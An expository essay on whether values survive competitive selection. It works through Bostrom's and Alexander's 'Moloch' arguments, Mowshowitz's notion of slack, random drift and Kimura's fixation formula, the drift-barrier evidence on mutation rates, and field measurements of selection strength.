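# Slack in Competitive Selection: Why Values Can Survive Imperfect Competition

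## Why competition might erode values, and what slack means

Slack is a competitor's room to depart from the most competitive behaviour without being eliminated. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays and stays in business has some slack. The term is used in a debate about where competition leads in the long run. One side worries that if organisms, firms or societies compete hard enough for long enough, those that devote anything to art, leisure or kindness will lose out to those that devote everything to growth, until nobody is left who cares about anything but growth. This worry goes back at least to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. The other side replies that real competition is often weak, noisy and slow, and that many things that help nobody win still exist.

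The worry in its present form comes from two texts. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether evolution might keep producing ever more complex and capable beings while eliminating everything that makes their existence worth having. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) uses the name of a Canaanite god for the pressure that makes competitors give up what they value.

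### What selection requires

Selection happens wherever the members of a population differ (variation), they pass their differences on to their descendants or copies (heredity), and the differences affect how many descendants or copies each member leaves (differential propagation).

Genes meet these conditions, and so do business methods, religions and software. Firms run their warehouses differently, preserve their methods through manuals and training, and spread them when they open branches or when rivals imitate them. A religion passes from parents to children and from teachers to pupils, and spreads through large families or conversion. Programmers alter software, computers copy it almost perfectly, and the versions people install most often become the most common. Bostrom uses "reproductive success" in this wide sense, which covers having biological children, the spread of forms of organization,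 and the copying of "uploads", hypothetical minds made by scanning a brain and running it on a computer.

Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants a competitor leaves, or the expected amount it grows. The definition uses expected values because chance events, such as lightning strikes, can kill even the fittest animal. The selection coefficient, written *s*, is the proportional fitness advantage or disadvantage of one variant over another, per generation. If one type leaves 99 offspring for every 100 its rival leaves, then *s* against it is 0.01, or 1%. A non-fitness value is something an agent cares about that does not help it survive, grow or multiply, and may hinder it.

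Which variant is fitter depends on the level at which competition takes place. *Studies On Slack* (Alexander, 2020) illustrates this with cancer. A cell that divides without restraint outgrows its neighbours, but bodies that keep their cells in check leave more descendants. Similarly, an executive who spends the day on office politics may beat a colleague who works on the product, while a firm full of such executives loses to its rivals. An argument that competition destroys some value therefore has to specify the level.

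The analogy between markets and evolution has limits. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critique on the blog Nintil, objects that evolution is blind trial and error, whereas people can see a shortage coming, understand the trap they are in, and learn from anyone. This is true and important, but foresight and imitation can also make a value disappear, even when everyone who held it survives. A ruthless practice can spread through an industry faster by imitation than by the bankruptcy of firms that don't adopt it. Bostrom notes that societies that expect to lose a contest may cut back on what they value before any rival has overrun them.

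### The erosion argument, premise by premise

Alexander's simplest example is a colony of rats on an island. The first arrivals have more food than they can eat and spend their days making art. They breed until the island can't feed any more. Then one sect gives up art to forage more, so a few more of its members survive each season, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

Bostrom's two versions are set in the future. In one, uploads hire specialist modules to do their arithmetic, talking and eventually decision-making, because doing these things themselves is less efficient, much as growing your own vegetables is less efficient than buying them. This could end in an immensely productive society with no conscious beings. In the other, there are still conscious beings, but they no longer have fun, because constant drudgery turns out to be the fittest way to live. In both versions,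 the losers are what he calls "eudaemonic agents", conscious beings who do some things for their own sake.

*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* draws a useful line around such cases. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two players each gain by betraying the other and both end up worse off, nobody dies out or gives way to a replacement. The outcome is bad and then the game is over. The rats, cut-throat firms and cancer cells belong to a different kind of story, one in which a population changes step by step in a fixed direction. That story needs all of the following premises:

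- Variation: agents differ in what they value and in how much they will give up for it.
- Heredity: their descendants, successors or copies keep those values.
- Cost: some of the values reduce fitness.
- Detection: the cost is large enough, against the background of luck, to show up in who multiplies.
- Time: the same pressure lasts long enough to finish the job.
- Reach: nothing stands between the more competitive types and the resources of everyone else.

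Accurate copying would not eliminate variation. Bostrom grants that advanced beings could check their copies so carefully that random errors almost never got through. But new types would still arise when minds learned, grew or combined modules in untried ways, and a society that forbade all of this would stagnate. Besides, some people alive now would happily give up their leisure to make many copies of themselves. If the starting population already contains such fitness-maximizers, error-free copying only preserves them.

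Bostrom sees no strong reason to think either that competition will erode values or that it won't. He uses the argument against people who trust evolution to turn out well.

### What a 1% disadvantage does

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large population holds a costly value and everyone else does not. With a selection coefficient *s* against the holders, the ratio of holders to non-holders shrinks by the factor 1 − *s* in each generation:

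$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1-s)^t \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If holders start as half the population, the ratio is 1. With *s* at 1%, the ratio falls to 0.99^100, or 0.366, after 100 generations, which leaves holders at about 27% of the population (0.366/1.366). Their share falls to 1% when the ratio reaches 1/99, after about 457 generations (ln 99 / −ln 0.99). The same decline takes about 4,600 generations at a disadvantage of 0.1%, and 44 at 10%.

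If a human generation is 25 years, 457 generations take over 11,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm, but with a new generation every day they take fifteen months. Bostrom thinks uploads could double their numbers in days or less, so a small disadvantage that matters little to a human family could quickly determine which values survive among uploads.

The formula is a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, which is the standard tool of evolutionary game theory and central to *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*. A type's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its fitness and the population's average. Looking only at shares can mislead, because a type's numbers can rise while its share falls. If the competitive type grows by 3% a generation and the holders of the costly value grow by 1.97%, then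 after 457 generations the holders are down to 1% of the population, but there are more than 7,000 times as many of them as at the start.

Bostrom separates these two ways of losing. In the first, competitors take the eudaemonic agents' resources, and the agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents' numbers don't fall, but they become a shrinking fraction of the whole. He considers the second a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizers use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something better. He also doubts that a tiny minority could keep its property forever. Someone who mainly wants eudaemonic lives to continue somewhere can worry less about their shrinking share, as long as they keep their property.

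The calculation also assumes perfect heredity, and small departures from it change the result considerably. If a fraction *u* of the competitive type's offspring takes up the disadvantageous value in each generation, the holders' share of the population settles at *u*/*s* instead of falling to zero. With *s* at 1% and conversions at 0.1%, they remain a tenth of the population indefinitely. Conversions in the other direction reduce that share, and Bostrom requires that the two flows at least balance.

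### Four reasons why the process is incomplete

Alexander himself asks why the world still contains art and kindness if all this is right. He gives four answers, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) and the Nintil critique both go through them.

Excess resources can suspend competition for a while, as when a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor and gives the animals nearby more food than they can use. Alexander thinks industrial civilization is in a similar period of temporary abundance. According to the Nintil critique, fertility in rich countries has fallen below two children per woman, so population there will not catch up with resources. But a minority can grow fast even when the average is low. Bostrom reads low fertility as a sign that human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. People evolved to want sex and to care for children, but few want to maximize their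 descendants; if they did, many more would try to donate to sperm banks. He expects that if current conditions persisted, a stronger wish for children, or an aversion to contraception, would spread through genes or culture. Whether that happens depends on how reliably children inherit or adopt their parents' traits. For example, a community whose couples raise six children but lose four of them to the outside world does not grow.

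Abundance keeps less competitive types alive, and it may change which traits matter, since skill at finding food matters little when food is plentiful. But it does not make fitness equal, so fitter types still gain share.

The next reason is physical limits, which sometimes make the cruel option inefficient. Alexander's example is slavery. He argued that an owner who treats slaves very badly gets less work out of them, and that the brutal system of the American South survived only because governments propped it up. This history is disputed. The Nintil critique cites the economic historian Robert Fogel's view that Southern slavery was economically efficient. If Fogel was right, physical limits protected slaves much less than Alexander supposed.

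Many contests also reward serving people. Firms win by pleasing customers, and politicians by pleasing voters. Alexander thinks this link is fragile. He imagines coffee growers who find a pesticide that raises their yield but sickens their customers, who don't know about it. Mowshowitz replies that poisons do not, in fact, keep turning up in coffee. According to the Nintil critique, this is because an independent laboratory, the government or the customers eventually find out, and the growers face a lawsuit. Whether this safeguard works depends on how fast buyers find out compared with how fast the cheating growers gain market share.

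The last reason is coordination, by which Alexander means laws, guilds, social codes and anything else that changes people's incentives. He considers it the only possible long-term answer. He thinks the others are temporary because better technology helps competitors use up surpluses, get around physical limits and find gaps between what sells and what people want.

### Slack, and the premises it undercuts

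Mowshowitz rightly calls the list of four incomplete. It leaves out luck, distance, changing conditions and the difficulty of finding a better strategy. *Slack* is a name for what all of these have in common, and Alexander credits Mowshowitz with both the word and the concept in *Studies On Slack*.

Alexander uses "slack" in two ways. The first describes an environment, where slack is the opposite of total competition and increases the more chance decides who survives. The second describes a competitor's reserves. Anyone who wants to challenge an aircraft manufacturer must build a giant factory and lose money for years, which a billionaire can survive but most people cannot. Both uses fit the definition at the start of this section, since each describes how far and how long a competitor can stray before it fails.

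Each source of slack works by making one or more premises of the erosion argument false.

| Premise | What makes it fail |
|---|---|
| Variation | More competitive designs are slow or expensive to find, or lie on the far side of worse ones |
| Heredity | Children, recruits or copies do not keep the values of those they came from |
| Cost | The valued trait pays for itself, or comes attached to one that does |
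| Detection | Chance outweighs a small difference in fitness |
| Time | Conditions change, or generations pass slowly |
| Reach | Distance, a dominant market position or an enforced rule keeps rivals out |

*Moloch and multi-level selection* summarizes Mowshowitz's own objections, which fall in several of these rows. Uncertainty weakens detection, and a changing environment shortens the time any one pressure has to act. Even a company bent on profit consists of people with other concerns. This last objection is about heredity, because a firm keeps hiring from a population whose values come from families and schools, so it takes in non-fitness values at a steady rate, much like the converts in the calculation above.

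### Three claims that people run together

The claim that slack exists is separate from the claims that it lasts and that it preserves what people value, but people often present evidence for one as evidence for all three.

*Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz's sequel to *Moloch Hasn't Won*, argues briefly that slack exists. Perfect competition would destroy all value, but value remains, so competition is imperfect. Perfect competition here is the economist's ideal, with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full knowledge and no transport costs. These conditions push the price down to the cost of production and leave nothing over for other purposes. The argument moves a little too fast, because a value can survive so far either because selection is blocked or merely because it is unfinished. In the worked example, a quarter of the population still held the value that put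 them at a disadvantage after 100 generations, even though nothing protected it.

Mowshowitz's stronger argument is that people had plenty of good things in their lives before industrialization, when most of them lived near subsistence. But Bostrom suggests why some of those things might have helped people compete. Dancing, joking and giving feasts can work like a peacock's tail, as signals of health, wealth or status that weaker rivals cannot fake. To the extent that these activities survived because they were useful, they are weak evidence of slack. Small families are much clearer evidence. Couples who could raise six children and choose to have one are far from maximizing their fitness, and nothing eliminates them for it within their lifetimes.

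Whether slack lasts depends on where it comes from. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that examples of cooperation refute Alexander only if they would have survived without the present surplus. Bostrom adds that even display that is useful now may become unnecessary if an auditor can inspect agents directly. Mowshowitz concedes part of this, since his case is about the world as it is and he accepts that it would not hold against an extremely powerful optimizer.

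The claim that slack preserves values has the least support. Alexander's main interest is in how slack helps evolution reach better designs, such as an eye whose first parts are useless alone, and he describes it as "the Taoist art of winning competitions by not trying too hard at them". That kind of slack may only produce a stronger competitor later. Some things that survive without being useful are also not worth having. Bostrom's example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. And when a value puts its holders at no significant disadvantage, selection neither eliminates nor preserves it, so its share of the population can rise or fall by chance.

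## Random drift and the smallest advantage that selection can act on

The number of competitors mainly determines how small a disadvantage must be for chance to outweigh it. The earlier calculation of how a 1% disadvantage erodes a value assumed a population so large that individual luck averages out. Among only 20 competitors, luck matters enough that a 1% disadvantage barely affects who wins. The mathematics comes from population genetics, the study of how genes spread, but it requires only variants and copies, so it applies to other competitors wherever its assumptions hold.

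### How chance replaces one type with another

Suppose 10 of 20 competitors hold a value that doesn't affect fitness. Each of the 20 members of the next generation is a copy of a competitor picked at random, and the same competitor can be picked more than once. On average, 10 of the copies hold the value, but the actual number is typically off by about two. If it is 12, the next round starts from 12, because nothing pulls the number back to 10. The number wanders until it reaches 0 or 20, then stays there because a type with no members left can't be copied. This takes about 28 generations on average. Biologists call the process random drift, or genetic drift, and this idealized version of it the Wright–Fisher model, after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher.

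If a type's share is *p*, chance typically changes it in one generation by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of competitors. For a type that makes up half the population, this is 11 percentage points among 20 competitors and half a point among 10,000. A 1% advantage adds a quarter of a point per generation in both cases. But random changes partly cancel over time, while the advantage always raises the share. After 100 generations among 10,000 competitors, the advantage has raised the share by 23 points and chance has moved it by about 5. Among 20 competitors, one type has usually taken over long before then.

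### Why the effective number is smaller than the head count

Individuals in real populations do not all have the same chance of reproducing, so biologists use the effective population size, *Ne*. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues define it in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* as the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. *Ne* is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals.

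Unequal reproduction is one reason drift can be stronger than expected from the number of competitors. If 1,000 of 10,000 shops each inspire ten successors and the other 9,000 inspire none, chance is as strong as it would be among about 1,100 shops with equal odds of inspiring each successor.

Bottlenecks, which are temporary collapses in numbers, also have a lasting effect. *Ne* over many generations is roughly the harmonic mean of the population's size in each generation, so the smallest sizes affect it most. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 20 for one has an effective size of about 196.

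Linkage also lowers *Ne*. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a gene can spread or vanish because of its neighbours. Lafond and colleagues explain that the effect is strongest in organisms that reproduce by cloning, where all the genes stay together. Firms are somewhat similar, because a firm's attitude to its staff spreads or disappears along with its product, location and debts, most of which have nothing to do with that attitude.

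*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) uses an effective population size (*Ne*) of 10,000 for humans, although more than eight billion people are alive. Geneticists infer such figures from present genetic variation, which mostly built up when there were far fewer people.

### Kimura's formula

The geneticist Motoo Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962) calculates how likely a variant is to replace all its rivals, an outcome called fixation, when both selection and chance affect its spread. Kimura treated the variant's share of the population as a quantity that changes continuously. Selection sets the average change per generation, and chance sets the variance. The probability of fixation depends on the ratio of the average change to the variance.

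For a single new variant among *N* haploid competitors (organisms with one copy of each gene), the result is the form that James and Jain (2016), in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, use for asexual populations:

$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

Here *u* is the probability of takeover and *s* is the selection coefficient. The formula assumes that *Ne* equals the head count. As *s* approaches zero, *u* approaches 1/*N*, because each of *N* equally fit competitors has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of everyone.

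| New variant | Chance of takeover among 20 | Chance of takeover among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Neutral | 5.0% | 0.01% |
| 1% disadvantage | 4.1% | practically zero |

The 1% advantage raises the chance of takeover from 5% to 6% among 20 competitors, and about 200-fold among 10,000. If each type occasionally arose in a population of the other, and both did so equally often, the fitter type would prevail only about 59% of the time in the long run among 20 competitors.

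Even in the large population, the better variant disappears 98 times out of 100, usually while it is still rare. A neutral variant with a single copy has a 36.8% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, and a 1% advantage lowers that only to 36.4%. So a ruthless new practice can easily fail the first time somebody tries it, but this protects its rivals only for a while. If 50 people independently try it, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%.

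The odds that a value takes over also depend on how common it already is. If half of *N* competitors hold a value with a 1% disadvantage, the chance that they eventually replace the rest is 1/(1 + e^(*N*/100)). That is 45% for 20 competitors, 27% for 100, and about 1 in 22,000 for 1,000.

As a rule of thumb, a difference is effectively neutral when *s*, whether positive or negative, is well below 1/(2*Ne*). This threshold is 2.5% for an effective size of 20 and 0.005% for 10,000. The rule holds because selection takes roughly 1/*s* generations to change a population substantially, drift takes a number of generations proportional to *Ne*, and whichever is quicker largely decides the outcome. In organisms with two copies of each gene, a neutral variant that takes over needs about 4*Ne* generations on average to do so, according to *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant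 to reach fixation*. The shift from drift to selection is gradual, and a favourable variant at the threshold is already about one and a half times as likely to take over as a neutral one.

### From neutral evolution to the drift barrier

In 1968 Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most DNA changes that accumulate over evolutionary time spread by drift, without giving any advantage. If each of *N* haploid individuals produces new neutral variants at a rate *μ* per generation, *Nμ* of them appear each generation. Each has a 1/*N* chance of taking over, so the theory predicts that neutral variants replace one another at the rate *μ*, whatever the population size.

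Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta then developed the nearly neutral theory, in which many mutations are slightly harmful and their fate depends heavily on population size. A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% is effectively neutral when *Ne* is 1,000, but selection reliably removes it when *Ne* is a million. Small populations should therefore accumulate slightly harmful mutations that large ones get rid of.

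In Liu and Zhang's experiment, yeast deteriorated when selection was almost absent. They began with 96 lines of yeast that had a DNA repair gene disabled to speed up mutation, and repeatedly restarted each line from a single cell. This held *Ne* at about 10, so selection had little effect on mutations that changed fitness by 1% or less. After about 1,500 generations, average growth had fallen by 41% because less competitive variants had survived through drift.

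The American geneticist Michael Lynch used the same reasoning to explain why organisms stop improving. His main example, in *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010), is how accurately cells copy DNA. Harmful mutations greatly outnumber helpful ones, so selection favours more accurate copying. But each improvement leaves less to gain from the next. Suppose one in every 100 offspring in an asexual population carries a new harmful mutation. A variant that halves this rate gains an advantage of about 0.5%. If the rate is already one in a million, halving it brings an advantage of only 0.00005%, which is a tenth of the threshold in a population of 100,000. Meanwhile, random damage to the copying machinery keeps raising the error rate. Lynch called the point where progress stalls the "drift barrier". James and Jain calculate that, when harmful mutations reduce fitness enough, the lowest rate an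 asexual population can reach is of the order of 1/*N*.

### Do mutation rates follow population size?

If Lynch is right, species with a larger *Ne* should copy their DNA more accurately, and they do across very different forms of life. In the table below, most of the effective sizes come from Liu and Zhang and most of the mutation rates from Lafond and colleagues. The mouse rate comes from Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, and the bacterial rate from Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* gives the range of effective sizes listed for *Tetrahymena*, which also covers a related genus.

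| Organism | Effective population size | Mutations per DNA letter per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 3.5–5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Thale cress, a small plant | 400,000 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga | 40 million | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 400 million | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism | 90–280 million | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² |

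The human rate is about 1,600 times that of *Tetrahymena*. The bacterium is an exception to the pattern, since its effective size is larger than that of *Tetrahymena* but its rate is higher. The explanation in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) is that species with more coding DNA have more places where a mutation can do harm, so they gain more from a low rate per letter. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) found the same inverse relationship with *Ne* in 14 species for accidental insertions and deletions of DNA.

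Wei and colleagues tested the idea by growing *E. coli* for 1,000 days and starting each new culture from a larger or smaller sample of the old one, which gave effective population sizes of about 2.5 billion, 7.5 million and 1,300. Among bacteria that began with normal DNA repair, the rate of single-letter mutations rose 1.5-fold in the smallest populations and 1.3-fold in the middle ones, and did not rise significantly in the largest. This fits the drift barrier, but each combination of size and starting strain had only two populations. The rate rose far more, about 120-fold, when the bacteria received fresh food every ten days instead of daily. Wei and colleagues think that error-prone variants spread under this schedule along with helpful mutations they happened to produce.

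The evidence is weaker among vertebrates. Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues, in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, compared the genomes of parents and offspring in 68 species and found that species with a larger long-term *Ne* tend to have lower mutation rates. But those species also tend to breed at a younger age, which leaves less time for mutations to build up. Lafond and colleagues report that Brooke Weinstein and Scott Roy separated the effects of generation time and *Ne* in 2026 and found that generation time affected the mutation rate but *Ne* had no independent effect.

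de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026), also doubt that the drift barrier explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates. *Ne* varies much less within these groups than across the whole of life, so there is less for it to explain. They also find that rates per generation stay within about a tenfold range across animals whose generation times differ a thousandfold, which to them points to strong selection.

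Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2024), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, offer an explanation that keeps the drift barrier but changes its prediction. Some faults in DNA repair add mutations every year that an animal waits to breed. Such a fault does more damage per generation in late-breeding species, so *s* against it is larger. These species also tend to have a small *Ne*, and the two effects can cancel. In line with this, the yearly mutation rate in the sperm and eggs of mice is about five times the human rate, even though mice have the larger *Ne*.

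Liu and Zhang go further and argue that species are not at the drift barrier. By their estimates, the mutation rate is about 19 times the barrier in humans and more than 3,000 times in yeast. If yeast copied its DNA about as accurately as selection could make it, random mutations should nearly always make copying less accurate. But of the 44 yeast lines in which they could compare rates, 19 ended with significantly higher mutation rates and 13 with significantly lower ones, and in 10 of those 13 the rate had at least halved. They conclude that some other pressure, such as the time and energy that accurate copying takes, keeps the rate up. Beichman and colleagues think this time and energy explains little about mutation rates outside viruses.

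Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, object that biologists need the mutation rate to estimate *Ne*. Biologists divide a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so if they overestimate the mutation rate, they underestimate *Ne*, and these errors alone can create part of the inverse relationship between the two. Baehr and Call can predict mutation rates fairly well from body mass, genome size, generation time and temperature, though their data cover only 19 organisms.

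Kimura's formula and the rule of thumb still hold, because they follow from the arithmetic of random sampling. The dispute is about whether drift stops mutation rates from falling further. Drift probably contributes to the gap in mutation rates between humans and single-celled organisms, but the evidence that it explains the differences among vertebrates is poor.

### A few dozen states, firms or AI developers

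With 30 equal competitors the threshold is about 1.7%, so a value that puts its holders at a 1% disadvantage per generation is effectively neutral. The effective number of competitors is likely to be smaller, since a few states or firms usually account for most of the growth and imitation. But drift protects a value only when the disadvantage is small. Among 20 competitors, a new type with a 20% advantage has a 33% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a neutral one.

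The length of a generation matters as much as the number of competitors, for the reason Zhu and colleagues give for animals. States and large firms can last for decades, so a small yearly disadvantage adds up. A firm that grows by 1% less than its rivals each year is 39% smaller after 50 years than it would otherwise be. If its successors arise in proportion to its size, its disadvantage per generation is 39%, which is far too large for drift to outweigh among 30 competitors.

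Kimura's formula also treats each competitor's fate as a single random draw, which suits a bacterium better than a supermarket chain. The chain's growth depends on millions of sales, and most of the luck in them averages out. Luck that affects the whole firm, such as a bad chief executive or a war, does not. A steady cost outweighs chance after roughly (*σ*/*s*)² years, where *s* is now the yearly cost and *σ* is the typical random swing in a firm's yearly growth relative to its rivals. A 1% cost takes about 400 years to outweigh chance if the swings are 20 percentage points, and about four years if they are 2 points. A small number of competitors is therefore poor evidence of slack unless each of them faces large risks of its own.

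Managers can also act without waiting for selection, by finding a 1% waste in the firm's accounts and removing it within a year, however few rivals the firm has.

### Billions of copies of one design

Drift can still matter in a population of a billion digital agents, because copies of one design share its flaws. The same bug can disable all of them on the same day, and one court ruling can ban them all. The threshold falls to 0.00000005% only if the agents' outcomes are independent. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of just 0.01, the average over a billion copies is as noisy as the average over 100 independent agents.

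Kimura's 1962 paper covers a case of this kind, in which a variant's advantage fluctuates at random from one generation to the next. The fluctuations affect all its carriers at once, so a larger population does not average them out. Kimura showed that a variant that is better on average can be lost even from an unlimited population if the variance of its advantage is more than twice the mean. In his example, the mean is a tenth of the variance and the variant starts with 1% of the population. Its chance of taking over is about 3%, whereas a constant advantage would make its success practically certain. The condition is demanding, because an advantage that averages 1% would typically have to swing by more than 14 percentage points per generation to meet it.

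Only luck that differs between the rivals has this effect. Two quite different designs may have very different luck, and a billion copies of five designs can behave more like five competitors than like a billion. A value could then survive because its design was lucky. But if two versions of one design differ only in that value, the same bugs and bans affect both, and this shared luck cancels out. The remaining luck is mostly independent from copy to copy, so with a billion copies, selection would act against the value even if it caused only a tiny disadvantage.

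Developers can also test versions side by side before releasing them. About 40,000 trials of each version are usually enough to tell a 51% success rate from a 50% one. A developer who chooses versions this way can act on differences that chance would outweigh if the versions simply competed.

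## How strong natural selection is when measured in the wild

The 1% disadvantage in the earlier calculations was only an example. Since the 1980s, biologists have measured selection in wild plants and animals thousands of times, but they disagree about whether the results show weak or strong selection and whether it keeps changing direction. The disagreement is partly about which scale to use and partly about how much of the variation between estimates is sampling error.

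### The selection gradient

Most of these measurements use a method that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. A researcher measures a trait, such as beak depth, in many individuals and records which of them survive or how many offspring each one leaves. Dividing each individual's result by the population average gives its relative fitness, *w*, which averages 1. The researcher then fits a straight line through the data:

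$$w = 1 + \beta z$$

Here *z* is the individual's distance from the average trait value, and the slope *β* is the selection gradient. Researchers usually express *z* in standard deviations to compare traits as different as beak size and flowering date. About two-thirds of individuals usually lie within one standard deviation of the average.

Suppose the birds on an island raise five chicks each on average, and the gradient for beak depth is 0.16. Birds with beaks one standard deviation deeper than average then raise 5.8 chicks, and those with beaks one standard deviation shallower raise 4.2. If the researcher had measured winter survival instead, and half of all birds survived, the same gradient would mean survival rates of 58% and 42%.

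To convert a selection gradient into a selection coefficient, we need to know how much two types differ in the trait. If one type of bird has beaks a tenth of a standard deviation deeper than another's, a gradient of 0.16 gives it a fitness advantage of about 1.6%.

Birds with deep beaks may also be bigger overall, so Lande and Arnold fit several traits at once. The gradient for each trait is its slope with the other measured traits held constant. A related measure, the selection differential, includes the effects of correlated traits and equals how much selection shifts the trait's average within a generation. Offspring inherit only part of that shift. If the differential is 0.16 standard deviations and half of the variation is heritable, the average in the next generation moves by 0.08 standard deviations.

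### Weak on one scale, strong on another

*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) is the best-known survey. It gathered more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 field studies of 62 species, mostly on the size and shape of body parts. The median selection gradient was 0.16 in absolute value. The sizes of the gradients roughly follow an exponential distribution, with values near zero the most common and a long tail extending past 0.5. If the fit were exact, about one gradient in nine would be above 0.5. Kingsolver and colleagues concluded that selection on most traits is weak.

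Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing strengths of directional selection*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring traits as a proportion of their average. On this scale, a gradient of 1 means a 10% increase in the trait raises fitness by 10%. Fitness itself has a gradient of 1, so 1 is a natural benchmark for strong selection. In the 38 studies that reported enough detail, the median gradient was 0.54, so doubling a typical trait would raise fitness by 54%. A quarter of the gradients were above 1.34.

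Measured in standard deviations, the median gradient in these studies was only 0.09, lower than in the 2001 survey, so they had not found unusually strong selection. The two scales give different results because many traits vary little relative to their average. If the standard deviation of wing length is 5% of the average, a proportional gradient of 0.54 is only 0.027 per standard deviation. Doubling wing length would have a large effect on fitness, but wing lengths in the population never differ that much.

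The standard-deviation scale describes how much existing competitors differ in fitness because of a trait, while the proportional scale describes how steeply fitness changes with the trait. Both matter for slack. An animal that spends slightly less time foraging than its neighbours is within the range that the standard-deviation scale describes. An animal that gives up half its foraging time is probably far outside that range, and the proportional gradient is a better guide to how much fitness it loses, though the relationship may not be linear that far out.

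Hereford and colleagues also argue that 0.16 is not small even when measured in standard deviations. Most populations span at least four standard deviations, and over that range relative fitness would go from 0.68 to 1.32, so individuals at one end would leave about half as many offspring as those at the other.

### Why the estimates are probably too high

Averaging the absolute values of gradients inflates the result, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Traits under no selection, measured with a standard error of 0.1, would appear to have an average absolute gradient of 0.08. When Hereford and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could, their median fell to 0.31 on the proportional scale and 0.06 in standard deviations. Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues (2012) also found in *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* that the apparent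 strength of selection changed substantially after they allowed for sampling error and for similarities between estimates from the same study or species.

A formal meta-analysis tends to make an average more precise without necessarily bringing it closer to the true value (Calsbeek and McPeek, 2016). The 2001 survey found modest evidence of publication bias, with researchers less likely to publish estimates they could not distinguish from zero. Researchers also tend to study traits they expect to matter, such as the ornaments males use to attract mates.

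The environment can create a gradient without selection. A plant on good soil grows large and sets many seeds, so large plants appear fitter even if their size makes no difference. Most studies also measure only one part of fitness, such as survival through a single season. Hereford and colleagues roughly correct for this in birds. Their median proportional gradient for the number of offspring was 0.23, but a 10% rise in a bird's fecundity raises the population's growth rate by only about 2.5%. Multiplying 0.23 by that ratio, 0.25, gives a gradient of about 0.06 for fitness as a whole.

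Some errors make selection look weaker than it is. Organisms that die before they develop the trait never enter the data, and a sample of a few hundred can easily miss weak selection. But most of the known biases exaggerate selection on a typical trait, so I think 0.06 standard deviations is a better guess than 0.16.

### Many weak pressures add up

A typical trait explains very little of the variation in how many offspring individuals leave. In Hereford and colleagues' data, the median correlation between a trait and fitness, with the other measured traits held constant, was 0.11. A trait with that correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in fitness (0.11 squared).

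Hereford and colleagues doubted that a population could sustain selection on even 50 traits if selection on each were as strong as they found. This is a good argument against the larger estimates but a weaker one against the corrected ones. Each independent trait adds to the variance in fitness in proportion to the square of its gradient. If 50 traits each had a gradient of 0.06, relative fitness would have a standard deviation of 0.42, which is large but not absurd. If each had a gradient of 0.16, the standard deviation would be 1.13. Selection can therefore be weak on every trait and still make individuals differ greatly in fitness.

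The few studies that measured something close to total fitness find stronger selection. Kingsolver and Diamond (2011), in *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations*, report a median gradient of 0.26 for total fitness, compared with 0.08 for survival, 0.17 for mating success and 0.19 for fecundity. The figure for total fitness comes from only 57 estimates.

Biologists can also measure selection without examining particular traits. They compare the reproductive success of relatives to estimate how much of the variation in relative fitness offspring reliably inherit, called the additive genetic variance in fitness. According to a theorem of Ronald Fisher's, this variance equals the proportional rise in average fitness that selection produces in one generation. If the variance were 0.1, selection would raise average fitness by 10% per generation, unless harmful mutations or a worsening environment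 offset the gain. Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Variance in Fitness Indicates Rapid Contemporary Adaptive Evolution in Wild Animals*, applied this method to wild birds and mammals and concluded that they are adapting rapidly.

### Whether selection keeps reversing

Even strong selection would cause little lasting change if it favoured large birds one year and small ones the next. Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009), in *It's about time*, collected 5,519 estimates from 89 studies that measured selection repeatedly in the same populations. They found that the strength of selection often varied considerably from year to year and that its direction changed frequently, though they warned that sampling error could exaggerate the variation in strength.

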